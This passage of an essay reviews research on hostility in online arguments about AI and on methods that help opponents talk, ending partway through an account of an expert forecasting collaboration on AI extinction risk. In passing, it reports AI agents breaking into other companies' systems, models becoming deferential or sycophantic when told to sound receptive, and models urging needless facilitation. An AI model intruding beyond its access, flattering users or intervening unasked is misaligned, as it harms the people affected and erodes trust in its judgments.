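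In the polarized communities, these mistakes nearly canceled out. The researchers marked 27% of their hand-labeled posts as toxic, and the model marked 28%. In the general communities, the model marked too many posts as toxic (3.1%, compared with the researchers' 1.8%), so the true rate there may be below 4.4%. This correction is rough because it depends on only seven toxic posts. The model's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two kinds of community, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The polarized communities accounted for 19% of the posts that Zhang and colleagues counted, but 62% of the toxic ones.

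### Who attacks whom

| Type of community | Posts counted | Toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all posts that attack the other side, which is about 24% in the pro-AI communities and 14% in the anti-AI ones. In the general communities, no more than about 1.4% of posts were mainly attacks on people of any kind.

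These figures don't show that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic. In the other three pro-AI communities combined, the rate was 9.8%. When Zhang and colleagues treated each subreddit as one observation, they found no significant difference in toxicity between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities.

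The anti-AI communities also differ from one another. In r/clankers, named after an insult for robots and AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked the machines. Users attacked AI's supporters more often than AI systems and companies in only seven of the thirteen anti-AI subreddits that had enough toxic posts to compare. The 46.5% figure comes mainly from the three largest subreddits.

The labels for targets are also less reliable than the labels for toxicity. The researchers and the model both labeled 88 posts as toxic, but their labels for the target differed on 30 of them. The model mistook one side for the other in only five of those posts, so its results probably show the direction of the hostility correctly even if the exact percentages are off.

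Many of these insults can't have derailed an argument with their targets, because their targets weren't there. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning AI's supporters by hand while the bots that normally did it were out of order. Three years later, a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why his own community didn't have a bot like that. People who complain about their opponents in a forum that bans them may be venting, or they may be learning how to treat them elsewhere, and counting posts doesn't show which.

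### Growth since 2023

The toxicity rate in the polarized communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024. Since then the monthly rate has stayed between 26.7% and 35.2%, while in the general communities it never reached 8%. Major news increased the number of posts but did not make them noticeably ruder. In March 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, posts in the polarized communities rose by 141%, but the toxicity rate there stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

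The number of posts with enough text to label grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. At the rates above, toxic posts rose from about 30 a month to well over 1,000. This was mostly because more people were posting, though a regular reader could easily conclude that people were getting nastier. The data end before AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, so it's unknown whether those events had more effect than the Ghibli pictures did.

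### What a count of toxic posts leaves out

Zhang and colleagues labeled only the posts that start threads, not the comments underneath, where people mostly argue. They also studied only one platform, and they chose 21 of the communities because they were devoted to the conflict. The 30.0% figure comes from places where people go to fight about AI, so it isn't a good estimate for arguments at work or over dinner.

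A count of toxic posts would also miss most changes of subject, including Mara's polite turn to art. A toxicity detector would probably have missed her accusation about Tom's motive too, and flagged nothing until he said "Luddite".

Counting particular words wouldn't work much better. Zhang and colleagues considered collecting only posts that contained terms such as "AI bro", "clanker" and "luddite", but the strict version of this search would have kept only 29.6% of a sample from the polarized communities, because people often express the conflict through pictures, titles and allusions.

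No known study has coded whole AI threads turn by turn, which researchers would have to do to find out how often arguments about AI turn into arguments about words or motives. They would need to mark the original claim, the point where somebody left it, what replaced it, and whether anyone went back to it. The lack of such a study is the biggest gap in the evidence, because without one nobody can say whether Mara and Tom's argument is typical.

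The closest evidence comes from a study of Change My View, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. For *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) obtained about two million posts from the subreddit, including those that moderators had deleted for breaking its rules. Only 0.2% were personal attacks. In threads with a single attack, the attack was the last comment 48.6% of the time, though some of those threads may have ended there because moderators delete attacks. Habernal and colleagues connect this pattern to the popular belief that people start attacking when they run out of arguments, but only 11% of the attackers had made an ordinary argument in the thread first, and about two thirds had not taken part in it at all.

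Habernal and colleagues also found that accusations of motive would be hard to code. They asked 16 people to sort each of 200 attacks into the types that philosophers use, such as plain abuse, charges of hypocrisy and guilt by association. The participants could recognize abuse, which made up 41% of the attacks, but they agreed very little about the other types, partly because a single comment often mixed several. A turn-by-turn study of AI threads would need clearer categories than these.

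Change My View is unusually polite. On CreateDebate, another site for arguments, *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (2022) found personal attacks in 31.23% of posts, with a disproportionate number coming from small groups of very active users. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) cites an estimate that about 1% of comments are antisocial on the discussion pages where Wikipedia's editors plan their articles. The table lists these figures alongside those for AI and an older figure for news sites quoted by Habernal and colleagues.

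| Where people were arguing | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change My View | Personal attacks | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | Antisocial comments | About 1% |
| General AI subreddits | Toxic posts | 4.4% |
| Comments under online news | Uncivil comments | 19.5% |
| Polarized AI subreddits | Toxic posts | 30.0% |
| CreateDebate | Personal attacks | 31.2% |

The researchers defined what they counted in different ways, so small differences in the table mean nothing. The large ones suggest that where people argue affects the rate of attacks at least as much as the topic does. Change My View and CreateDebate both exist for arguing about contentious subjects, yet their rates differ by a factor of about 150. Change My View has strict rules and moderators who enforce them. It also attracts people who say they are willing to change their minds, so the rules may not be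 the only reason for its lower rate.

### Early signs that a conversation will turn sour

Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested whether conversations that end in a personal attack already look different at the start. They searched Wikipedia's discussion pages for conversations that two editors began politely but in which one of them later attacked someone. They paired each with a conversation on the same page that stayed civil, so that differences in topic wouldn't affect the result. In each of the 1,270 pairs, they compared only the first comment and the first reply.

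Conversations that later led to a personal attack more often opened with a direct question, such as "Why's there no mention of it?", or with a sentence starting with "you". Those that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "it seems". Replies in the conversations that led to attacks also used "you" more, while replies in the civil ones had more sentences starting with "I" or "we". When the person who later attacked had opened the conversation, the other editor tended to push back with "you" as well.

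These signs only weakly predict which conversations will turn sour. A statistical model that saw only the first exchange picked the conversation that would turn sour in 61.6% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Human volunteers were right 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. The findings are also correlations. A blunt question may annoy the other person, or it may just show that the writer was already annoyed, so adding phrases like "it seems" may not keep a conversation civil.

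The signs may also predict insults but not other kinds of collapse. When Mara said that the pictures weren't art anyway, she asked no question and didn't say "you". Unlike two strangers arguing about AI, Wikipedia's editors have an article to finish together, which gives them a reason to stay on the subject.

### Twitter, Bluesky and Truth Social

Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, looked beyond Reddit. Brooks started with about 50 Twitter accounts that he thought discussed AI well, followed the links between accounts to find others that such people pay attention to, and had a language model summarize the views in 400,000 tweets from about 740 of them. He then sorted the accounts into five groups:

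- people who expect powerful AI soon and think that good institutions and engineering can make it safe
- people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium
- people who want to build general AI as quickly as possible
- people who want AI models to be open to everyone, so that a few companies don't control them
- people who doubt that today's methods lead to general AI and care more about present harms

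Two of these groups worry about existential risk but disagree about whether to keep building AI, a difference that the word "doomer" hides. The press's guides to the debate don't list supporters of open models as a separate camp. But a different set of 50 starting accounts might have produced different groups, and the people behind 740 of the best-connected accounts on the subject aren't typical of others.

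Dupuis compared Bluesky, whose users lean left, with Truth Social, whose users lean right. He collected about 500,000 Bluesky posts, and Brooks collected 70,000 Truth Social posts. GPT-5 then extracted claims from 10,000 posts on each platform and, for subjects discussed on both, listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, some of them duplicates.

Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and "slop" and ridiculed fears about superintelligence. They often treated using AI as a sign of laziness or stupidity. Truth Social users were more divided. Some also thought AI was all hype, but others cited Eliezer Yudkowsky in good faith. Users of both platforms distrusted technology billionaires and their motives, and worried about surveillance and fake videos. The left and the right therefore share a suspicion of motives, at least those of the companies.

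Brooks and Dupuis wrote that 64% of the claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social, but a reader pointed out that their own chart seemed to put the 64% under "somewhat negative". He also noted that a larger share of claims was very negative on Truth Social than on Bluesky. Dupuis thanked him and described the work as fairly low-effort and exploratory. Dupuis remained confident that Bluesky has very little praise for AI, having failed to find any when he searched by hand. GPT-5 also sometimes interpreted jokes and sarcastic posts as the opposite of what their writers meant. The analysis is useful for suggesting what to study. Dupuis's impression was that the two sides were less polarized over AI than over more familiar political issues.

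### Why people see so much hostility

What people choose to share may partly explain why the AI debate has such a bad name, even if personal attacks are rare in general AI communities. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing party about twice as often as posts about the account's own party. Each extra word referring to the other side, such as "Republicans" or the name of a Democratic senator, was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that people would share a post. This effect was about 4.8 times as strong as that of a word expressing negative emotion. Posts about the other side also drew many more "angry" reactions.

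Rathje and colleagues found a correlation between mentioning opponents and being shared, and a word about opponents isn't necessarily hostile. One of the most shared posts from a liberal news account announced that the House had impeached President Trump. It counted as a post about the other side because it named him, but people presumably shared it because it was important news. The study also covered politicians and the press, not arguments about AI. Still, somebody who writes about AI for a living and checks which posts do well may learn to write about "AI bros" or "doomers" instead of job figures without deciding to.

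People who were hostile in political discussions online were just as hostile face to face, and they tended to crave status, according to eight studies with 8,434 people in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021). The studies found little support for the common theory that the internet brings out the worst in ordinary people because they can't see each other's faces. *The internet does not turn people into trolls* (Ulvgraven, 2021) explains that few people feel personally attacked in either setting, but they often see others being attacked online, where a man who would spoil the evening for a dozen people by shouting in a bar can spoil it for thousands on Reddit.

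*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, it found the same link between online and offline hostility, and people who would take risks to gain status were more hostile. To the researchers' surprise, affective polarization didn't predict hostility. This is a problem for the idea that Mara and Tom's argument turns nasty because each dislikes the other's camp. Some people may be hostile in arguments about AI because they are hostile in general.

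Dislike of the other side may still contribute to hostility among politically active people. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) matched survey answers with more than nine million tweets from 2019 to 2021. Users who took part in politics more were also more hostile, and this link was stronger among those with more polarized feelings about political leaders. Hostile users also knew more about politics, posted more often and had more followers, so their tweets could reach more people. If the same holds for arguments about AI, the people a newcomer meets first will be better informed, more active and more hostile than most.

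### Has the public split into the same camps?

The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* covers 33,912 Reddit comments from the first six months after ChatGPT came out. Users of technology subreddits were strongly for or strongly against AI, while users of other subreddits were milder and mostly hopeful.

The public has since become more worried. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. With so few enthusiasts, the public does not divide into two opposing camps. The parties also hardly differed a year earlier, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily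 life*.

Republicans and Democrats differ on whether the government can regulate AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to do so effectively, and that 59% have little or none in companies to develop AI responsibly. In a March 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the government on this. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) confirms that Democrats were still the more doubtful party in February 2026. Republicans had previously been more doubtful, but President Trump had since replaced President Biden. Many people were probably responding to who was in the White House, and their views on what the rules should be may have changed much less.

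Data centers are the best test of whether AI is becoming a party issue, because pollsters have asked about them repeatedly. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that half of Americans opposed building one within three miles of their home by October 2026, up from 28% in January. In August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good.

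Journalists have described such results in opposite ways. In July, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes had become more polarized by party over six months. A few days later, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) stressed that opposition had grown among voters of all kinds. In September, the Associated Press reported that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) noted that Democrats accounted for much of the increase, despite the word "unified" in its headline. PBS News' headline, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), presented it as the only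 such issue.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose that opposition rises from 30% to 50% among Democrats and from 25% to 35% among Republicans. Both parties have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has tripled. The real figures from October are somewhat similar. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 80% of Democrats opposed a data center nearby and 4% supported one. Support was much higher among Republicans, but still only 24%.

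The same poll shows that the experts' camps fit ordinary voters badly. Nearly 55% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Yet only 29% of them would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it. Someone who wants development to continue but opposes a nearby data center would count as an accelerationist on national policy and a "decel" on local construction. Ramakrishnan and Sanders interviewed a Republican from Virginia who thinks data centers help the country compete but also worries about how much electricity they use.

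People who now share a worry about electricity may come to disagree about it once each party has an official line, if voters follow their parties as the students in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment did. Politicians were rushing to take positions before the November midterms. In January, candidates who favored building data centers had a slight advantage, but POLITICO found that Americans had since become more likely to oppose them.

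### Guessing how many people are hostile

Most people seem to think that online abuse comes from far more users than it does. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months, according to an earlier study. The average guess across three surveys was about 40%, but the figure in the study was 3.1%. Those accounts wrote about a third of everything on the platform, toxic or not, so people may have noticed how much abuse there was and assumed that it came from many users.

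The participants understood what the researchers meant by toxic. In the second survey, they looked at 20 comments and were good at identifying the ones the software had classed as severely toxic. All but eight of the 185 still guessed too high.

But how wrong they were depends on the threshold for severe toxicity. The 3.1% is the share of accounts that have posted at least one comment that nine in ten readers would be expected to find severely toxic. If the threshold is half of readers, the share rises to 33.1%, which isn't far below the average guess.

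In the third survey, Lee and colleagues told some participants the true figure. Those participants felt more positive afterward and were less likely to think Americans were in moral decline, but they didn't become more trusting of people in general.

This resembles false polarization, but Lee and colleagues asked about Reddit users as a whole rather than an opposing side, and their participants overestimated how many people behave badly rather than how extreme their opinions are. Researchers could test for false polarization in the AI debate by copying Robinson and colleagues' experiment on the abortion debate. They would ask members of r/antiai and r/DefendingAIArt whether artists should be paid when companies train on their work, whether people who use image generators are lazy, and whether AI should be banned from art. Each group would then guess the other's answers. If r/antiai members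 guessed that nearly everyone in r/DefendingAIArt opposes paying artists, but most supported it, the two communities would have spent years insulting each other over a question on which they largely agree.

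## What helps two people who disagree about AI harms?

Studies of difficult conversations often mix up three outcomes: liking the other person more, understanding their view, and changing one's own. A method can achieve one without the others. Members of r/antiai and r/DefendingAIArt might like each other better after discovering that they agree about paying artists, but still disagree about whether anyone should use an image generator. Mara could come to like Tom and still not understand why he blames publishers' budgets. Most of the evidence comes from arguments about subjects other than AI, such as guns, policing and party politics, and researchers have measured liking much better than they have measured understanding.

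### Wording that signals listening

Conversational receptiveness means using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) identified the words that make a writer seem receptive to someone who disagrees, and turned them into a recipe. The writer hedges claims ("perhaps", "sometimes"), emphasizes points of agreement, acknowledges the other view ("I understand that…") and phrases things positively where possible. The writer doesn't have to concede anything. Tom could say, "I understand that your commissions have halved, and I agree that's serious, but I think publishers' budgets may explain some of it."

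*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports a trial of brief instructions on receptive wording. In the trial, 729 American liberals and conservatives each wrote a reply to a political opponent. About half first read the instructions, and the rest read about a new species of fish. Another 2,328 people, who disagreed with the writers politically, then each answered one of these replies and rated how trustworthy, reasonable and likable its writer was, and how much they would want to interact with the writer again. In a repeat of the experiment, 1,787 people gave ratings without having to answer.

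| Average rating by opponents (1 to 5) | Untrained writers | Trained writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer, first experiment | 2.52 | 3.07 |
| The writer, repeat | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| Others who share the writer's politics, first experiment | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Others who share the writer's politics, repeat | 2.26 | 2.34 |

A few minutes of training in receptive language raised opponents' opinion of the writer by about half a point, but hardly changed their opinion of the writer's side. People who replied to trained writers also used more receptive language, although they knew nothing about the training. The effect on them was about a seventh as large as the effect on the writers. The researchers didn't test whether anyone changed their mind about politics.

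Other studies suggest that few people would have changed their minds. Readers told Yeomans and colleagues that messages written with the recipe seemed more persuasive, but this doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's view. Civic Science Fellows describes a study of conversations about vaccines in which receptiveness improved trust and willingness to engage, but the researchers could never show that it persuaded more people to get vaccinated. Julia Minson, who worked on the original recipe, wasn't surprised that a few minutes with a stranger online hadn't persuaded them. She thinks the benefit may come later, if people want to talk again.

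*Listen for a change?* reports a field experiment on whether listening to people makes them easier to persuade. According to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), 1,485 Americans had ten-minute video calls about unauthorized immigration with trained canvassers. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser listened well and whether the canvasser told a persuasive story. Good listening increased trust and made people less defensive, but it didn't make the canvassers more persuasive. *Harmony in Political Discourse?* (2025) likewise found that good listening made speakers more open to their political opponents without changing their political attitudes.

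The recipe is also harder to follow than it looks. Executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict how receptive their colleagues found them, and according to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people who are simply told to sound receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging. For an argument about AI harms, the bigger weakness is that people can word any point receptively. Mara could say, "I understand the comparison with photography, and I agree that some of these pictures are moving, but perhaps they aren't quite art." Tom would probably like her more for it, but they would still have stopped discussing illustrators' jobs.

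### Replies that changed minds on Reddit

On Change My View, a strictly moderated subreddit, people who post an opinion award a "delta" to any reply that changes it, and have to explain why. *Winning Arguments*, a 2016 study by Tan, Niculae and colleagues, covers more than 18,000 of these discussions. In the busier ones, about 30% of the original posters awarded a delta.

Tan and colleagues compared each successful reply with a similarly worded unsuccessful reply to the same post. The successful replies tended to be longer and calmer, with more hedges and more links to evidence. The most informative sign of success was using different words from the original post, presumably because those replies raised something the poster hadn't considered. A program that relied on this sign picked the successful reply in about 65% of pairs, compared with about 60% for choosing the longer reply and 50%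 for guessing.

People who replied a few times did better than those who replied once, but after five rounds with the same poster they had virtually no chance of a delta. This doesn't prove that long arguments harden people's views, because the posters still arguing by then may have been the ones nothing would persuade. Tan and colleagues are careful not to claim that any of the patterns they found are causal. New words aren't always a good sign either, since Mara introduced one when she brought up "art".

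*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) sorted arguments on the same subreddit into six types and found that personal experience was among the most likely to shift someone's view. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* similarly suggests, based on the canvassing experiment, that personal stories may matter more than how people deliver them. Mara's halved commissions might therefore move Tom more than a study of thousands of illustrators would, although one person's income is much weaker evidence. The least persuasive arguments were about relevance, so Tom probably wouldn't persuade Mara by telling her that art is beside the point, even though he would be right.

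*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between deltas given by posters who abandon their view, those who qualify it, and those who only admit that the other person made a good point. It also warns that the site's users choose to debate in good faith and that polarizing political topics are underrepresented.

### How Wikipedia's editors argue

*I Beg to Differ* (2021) collected 7,425 disputes between Wikipedia's editors. It gives the example of an editor who renamed the article "Climate change denial" to "Criticism of Climate Change", objecting that only one side uses the word "denial". If editors can't settle a dispute like this themselves, they take it to a mediator.

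*How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) is a closer study of 213 disputes, about half of which had gone to a mediator. An experienced annotator labeled the tactics in each comment. Some tactics, such as asking a question or suggesting a compromise, were attempts to reach an understanding. The rest were ways of countering an opponent, which the researchers ranked by adapting a hierarchy that Paul Graham proposed in 2008. The examples in the table are invented.

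| Level | Tactic | What Mara or Tom might say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name-calling or hostility | "You're a Luddite." |
| 1 | Attacking credibility | "You just want to sell AI." |
| 2 | Going off topic | "It isn't art anyway." |
| 3 | Policing the discussion | "There's no need to take that tone." |
| 4 | Stating or repeating a position | "Illustrators are losing work." |
| 5 | Counterargument | "Publishers may be cutting budgets for other reasons." |
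| 6 | Refutation | "Freelance covers rarely appear as job adverts." |
| 7 | Refuting the central point | "Here are the publishers' records, and they still hire as many illustrators." |

Disputes with a higher average level were less likely to reach a mediator, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.19). The causation could also run the other way, since editors may turn to insults once they see they are making no progress. An average also doesn't reflect the order of events, so a dispute that ended in insults scores the same as one that began with them.

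More encouragingly, half of the disputes recovered after an attack (anything at level 0 or 1), meaning that somebody later made at least a counterargument and nobody attacked again. The share was 59.2% in disputes that the editors settled themselves and 44.3% in those that went to a mediator. Another attack followed immediately only about a quarter of the time. Mara's remark about Tom's motive therefore needn't have ended the argument, although she and Tom, unlike the editors, don't have an article to finish.

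Attacks on credibility often came in the same comment as a counterargument, which gives the other person something to answer besides the attack. Editors who commented more than once also varied their tactics, with a typical gap of four levels between their best and worst, so someone who has just said "Luddite" may also be capable of a refutation. These figures depend on one annotator's judgment, and level 1 includes attacks on an argument's credibility as well as on a person's.

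### Methods with little testing behind them

Before replying to an opponent, a speaker can describe the opponent's view, ask whether the description is right, and correct it until the opponent accepts it. This should help most with understanding, because it can bring out unstated premises. Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, reports a study of how accurately people can describe beliefs they disagree with. Most did quite well, and those who did better were less hostile. But less hostile people may have listened more in the past, and the study didn't test whether restating a view during an argument improves the argument. Restating also takes patience, and it can sound like mockery if the speaker deliberately gets the view wrong.

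Replacing a disputed word with its meaning is Chalmers's test applied in conversation. No one seems to have tried it with people who are actually arguing. Researchers could take pairs who disagree about whether "AGI" is close, forbid half the pairs to use the term, and then ask everyone to write down what they and their partner still disagree about. If the method works, partners who couldn't say "AGI" should give answers more similar to each other's than partners who could.

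Double crux is a search for a claim that both people's views depend on. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, developed it. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't, and either would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles. To find such a claim, each person lists what would change their own view, and they compare lists until they find a shared item that they disagree about.

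The essay *Double Crux* describes two people who disagree about a conclusion, A, and share a crux, B. Both accept that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false, so they disagree about A only because they disagree about B. They have made progress even before finding out who is right, because they now agree on what the answer depends on and can look for evidence together.

The evidence for double crux is thin. CFAR's instructors once taught it to half of a workshop and taught the other half general principles for good discussion. They thought the double crux group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterward, but the comparison was informal and they had taught the method themselves. Many disagreements also have no double crux. If Mara has several separate objections to image generators, no single answer would change her overall view of them, though she and Tom could still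 look for a crux about jobs alone.

### Help from a language model

Few people remember advice on receptive wording when they are angry. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply the wording for them. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early model. At every second turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was just more polite. The person could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original message, and chose a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

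The partners benefited more than the people with the assistant. If their opponent received at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents' views in general, or about 6 points higher if the chat lasted long enough for four suggestions. Views on guns changed no more with the assistant than without it. Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

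The partners felt better understood, but nobody tested whether they could describe each other's views more accurately. The suggestions also didn't change the topic of each message. An assistant like this would have helped Mara say more kindly that the pictures aren't art, but she needed one that would point out that she and Tom had stopped discussing jobs.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on harsher material in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, using replies from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model took human replies that had said the person was in the wrong and made them more receptive, keeping the verdict in 97.9% of cases. When 200 people saw a selection of original and rewritten replies side by side, they rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and expected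 the person who had asked to be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting replies that a model had originally written raised ratings by only 0.13 points. The raters were onlookers, though, and the people who had asked might have felt differently.

One objection to using a model to soften a message is that it may drop the disagreement too. Isley and colleagues found that simply telling a model to be more receptive can also make it defer more to the user, but having the model settle on its own judgment first largely solved the problem. Someone using a model this way could similarly write down their claim beforehand and check that the softened message still makes it.

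Another objection is that models interfere when nobody needs help. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) examined 36 cases in which models and people disagreed most strongly about whether a discussion needed a facilitator's help. People mostly saw no need, while the models often recommended encouragement, even after remarks such as "Thank you" and "Hi". Cases chosen for strong disagreement don't show how often models make this mistake.

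A chatbot can also stand in for the opponent. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people chat with a bot that argued against their most polarized political view. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, one version of the bot was blunt, a second was receptive, and a third was receptive and practiced active listening. Arguing with a bot made people's positions less extreme. The receptive versions did more to improve people's feelings toward human opponents and made them more willing to talk to them in future. Perhaps the arguments changed people's views and the bot's manner changed their feelings.

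The results of *DeliberationBench* (2026) fit this explanation. The study had Americans discuss political questions with one of six language models, and 43.8% of those who discussed generative AI policy said the conversation had changed their views. Participants liked some models considerably more than others, but the models didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs. Mara might therefore learn more about illustrators' jobs from a model than from Tom, but this wouldn't help her understand Tom.

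### Mara and Tom try again

Mara's first turn needs no correction, because she made a claim and gave a reason for it. In the second turn, Tom could restate her view before answering it: "Your commissions have halved, and you think publishers are using programs like ours instead. Is that right?" Mara hadn't stated the last part, so his question makes her premise explicit. Tom can then mention the job adverts and the publishers' budgets, as he did before.

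In the third turn, Mara could answer his figure instead of turning to art. She could refute his point in receptive wording by saying that she can see why rising job adverts look reassuring, but that they rarely include freelance covers, and that she would like to see figures for freelancers.

Suppose she says that the pictures aren't art anyway. Tom still doesn't have to talk about photography. In the fourth turn, he could reply, "Let's say it isn't art, because nobody drew it. Are publishers buying it instead of your covers?" He replaces the word "art" with what he thinks she means by it, which doesn't weaken his case because none of his evidence depended on the word. He also returns to her claim without telling her that she left it.

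By the fifth turn Mara may distrust Tom's figures. She could say, "You sell these programs, so I'd like numbers from someone who doesn't." This is a fair way to bring up his financial interest because it asks for better evidence.

In the sixth turn, Tom could accept that and look for a double crux by saying, "I do make my living from this, so don't take my word for it. What would change your mind?" Mara might say she would reconsider if the publishers who dropped her were using fewer covers of every kind. Tom might say he would reconsider if they were using as many as before but making them with generators. They could then ask those publishers. If two were publishing fewer books and three had switched to generators, Mara and Tom would both have been partly right, and they would know roughly how much each explanation accounted for.

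The publishers might refuse to answer. The conversation is also invented, and although these replies were available, a real illustrator who had lost half her income might not feel like making them.

### Can civility protect the stronger party?

She might reasonably ask why she should choose her words so carefully. Tom can stay calm because he has nothing to lose from the conversation. If onlookers side with whoever is more polite, he starts with an advantage. A company can likewise thank its critics, acknowledge each of their concerns and change nothing. Argyle and colleagues accept that worries about overemphasizing civility are well founded, which they say is partly why they judged conversations by whether people felt respected and understood.

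The experiments on receptiveness found no sign that receptive speakers let the other person dominate them, and opponents became slightly more receptive in return. In an earlier study of 119 pairs of government executives, also described in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, the partner who started out less receptive did most of the adjusting. But the executives were colleagues on the same course, and the researchers left differences in power for future work. A receptive speaker may also lose standing with people other than the opponent. The full title of *Reputational Costs of Receptiveness* (2024) refers to when and why being receptive to opposing political views "backfires".

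If the less receptive person tends to follow the more receptive one, the person with less to lose can go first. Tom can acknowledge that Mara has lost work before she acknowledges anything he said. He also can't dismiss her claim because she is angry, since her commissions have halved whatever her tone. De Kock and colleagues rank complaining about how someone argues below simply stating a position.

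Talking with the other side is sometimes the wrong approach. The residents who got local officials to halt data center construction needed the officials' votes, and whether the companies felt understood made little difference. If Tom's employer trained its program on Mara's drawings without asking her, a lawyer may help her more than acknowledging Tom's point of view would.

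## What helps opposed experts and the wider public?

Conversation techniques can keep two people on the subject, but they don't give either person new evidence. Experts who disagree about AI have tried more demanding methods, including spending weeks on a single question and making predictions they can later check against events. Researchers have also tested ways to help large numbers of people reach agreement or stop misjudging each other. These methods have done more to clarify disagreements and reduce hostility than to resolve the disagreements.

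### Eight weeks on one question

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide together in advance how to test or map their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one on AI after an earlier project ended in deadlock. That project, in 2022, brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that the specialists hadn't included people who could make the case for AI risk well.

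The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in detail, as does a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Some of these 11 were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

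Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI took control permanently but left most people alive and prosperous wouldn't count, so this definition was narrower than the one most people in the debate use.

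The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each was asked to summarize the other's view.

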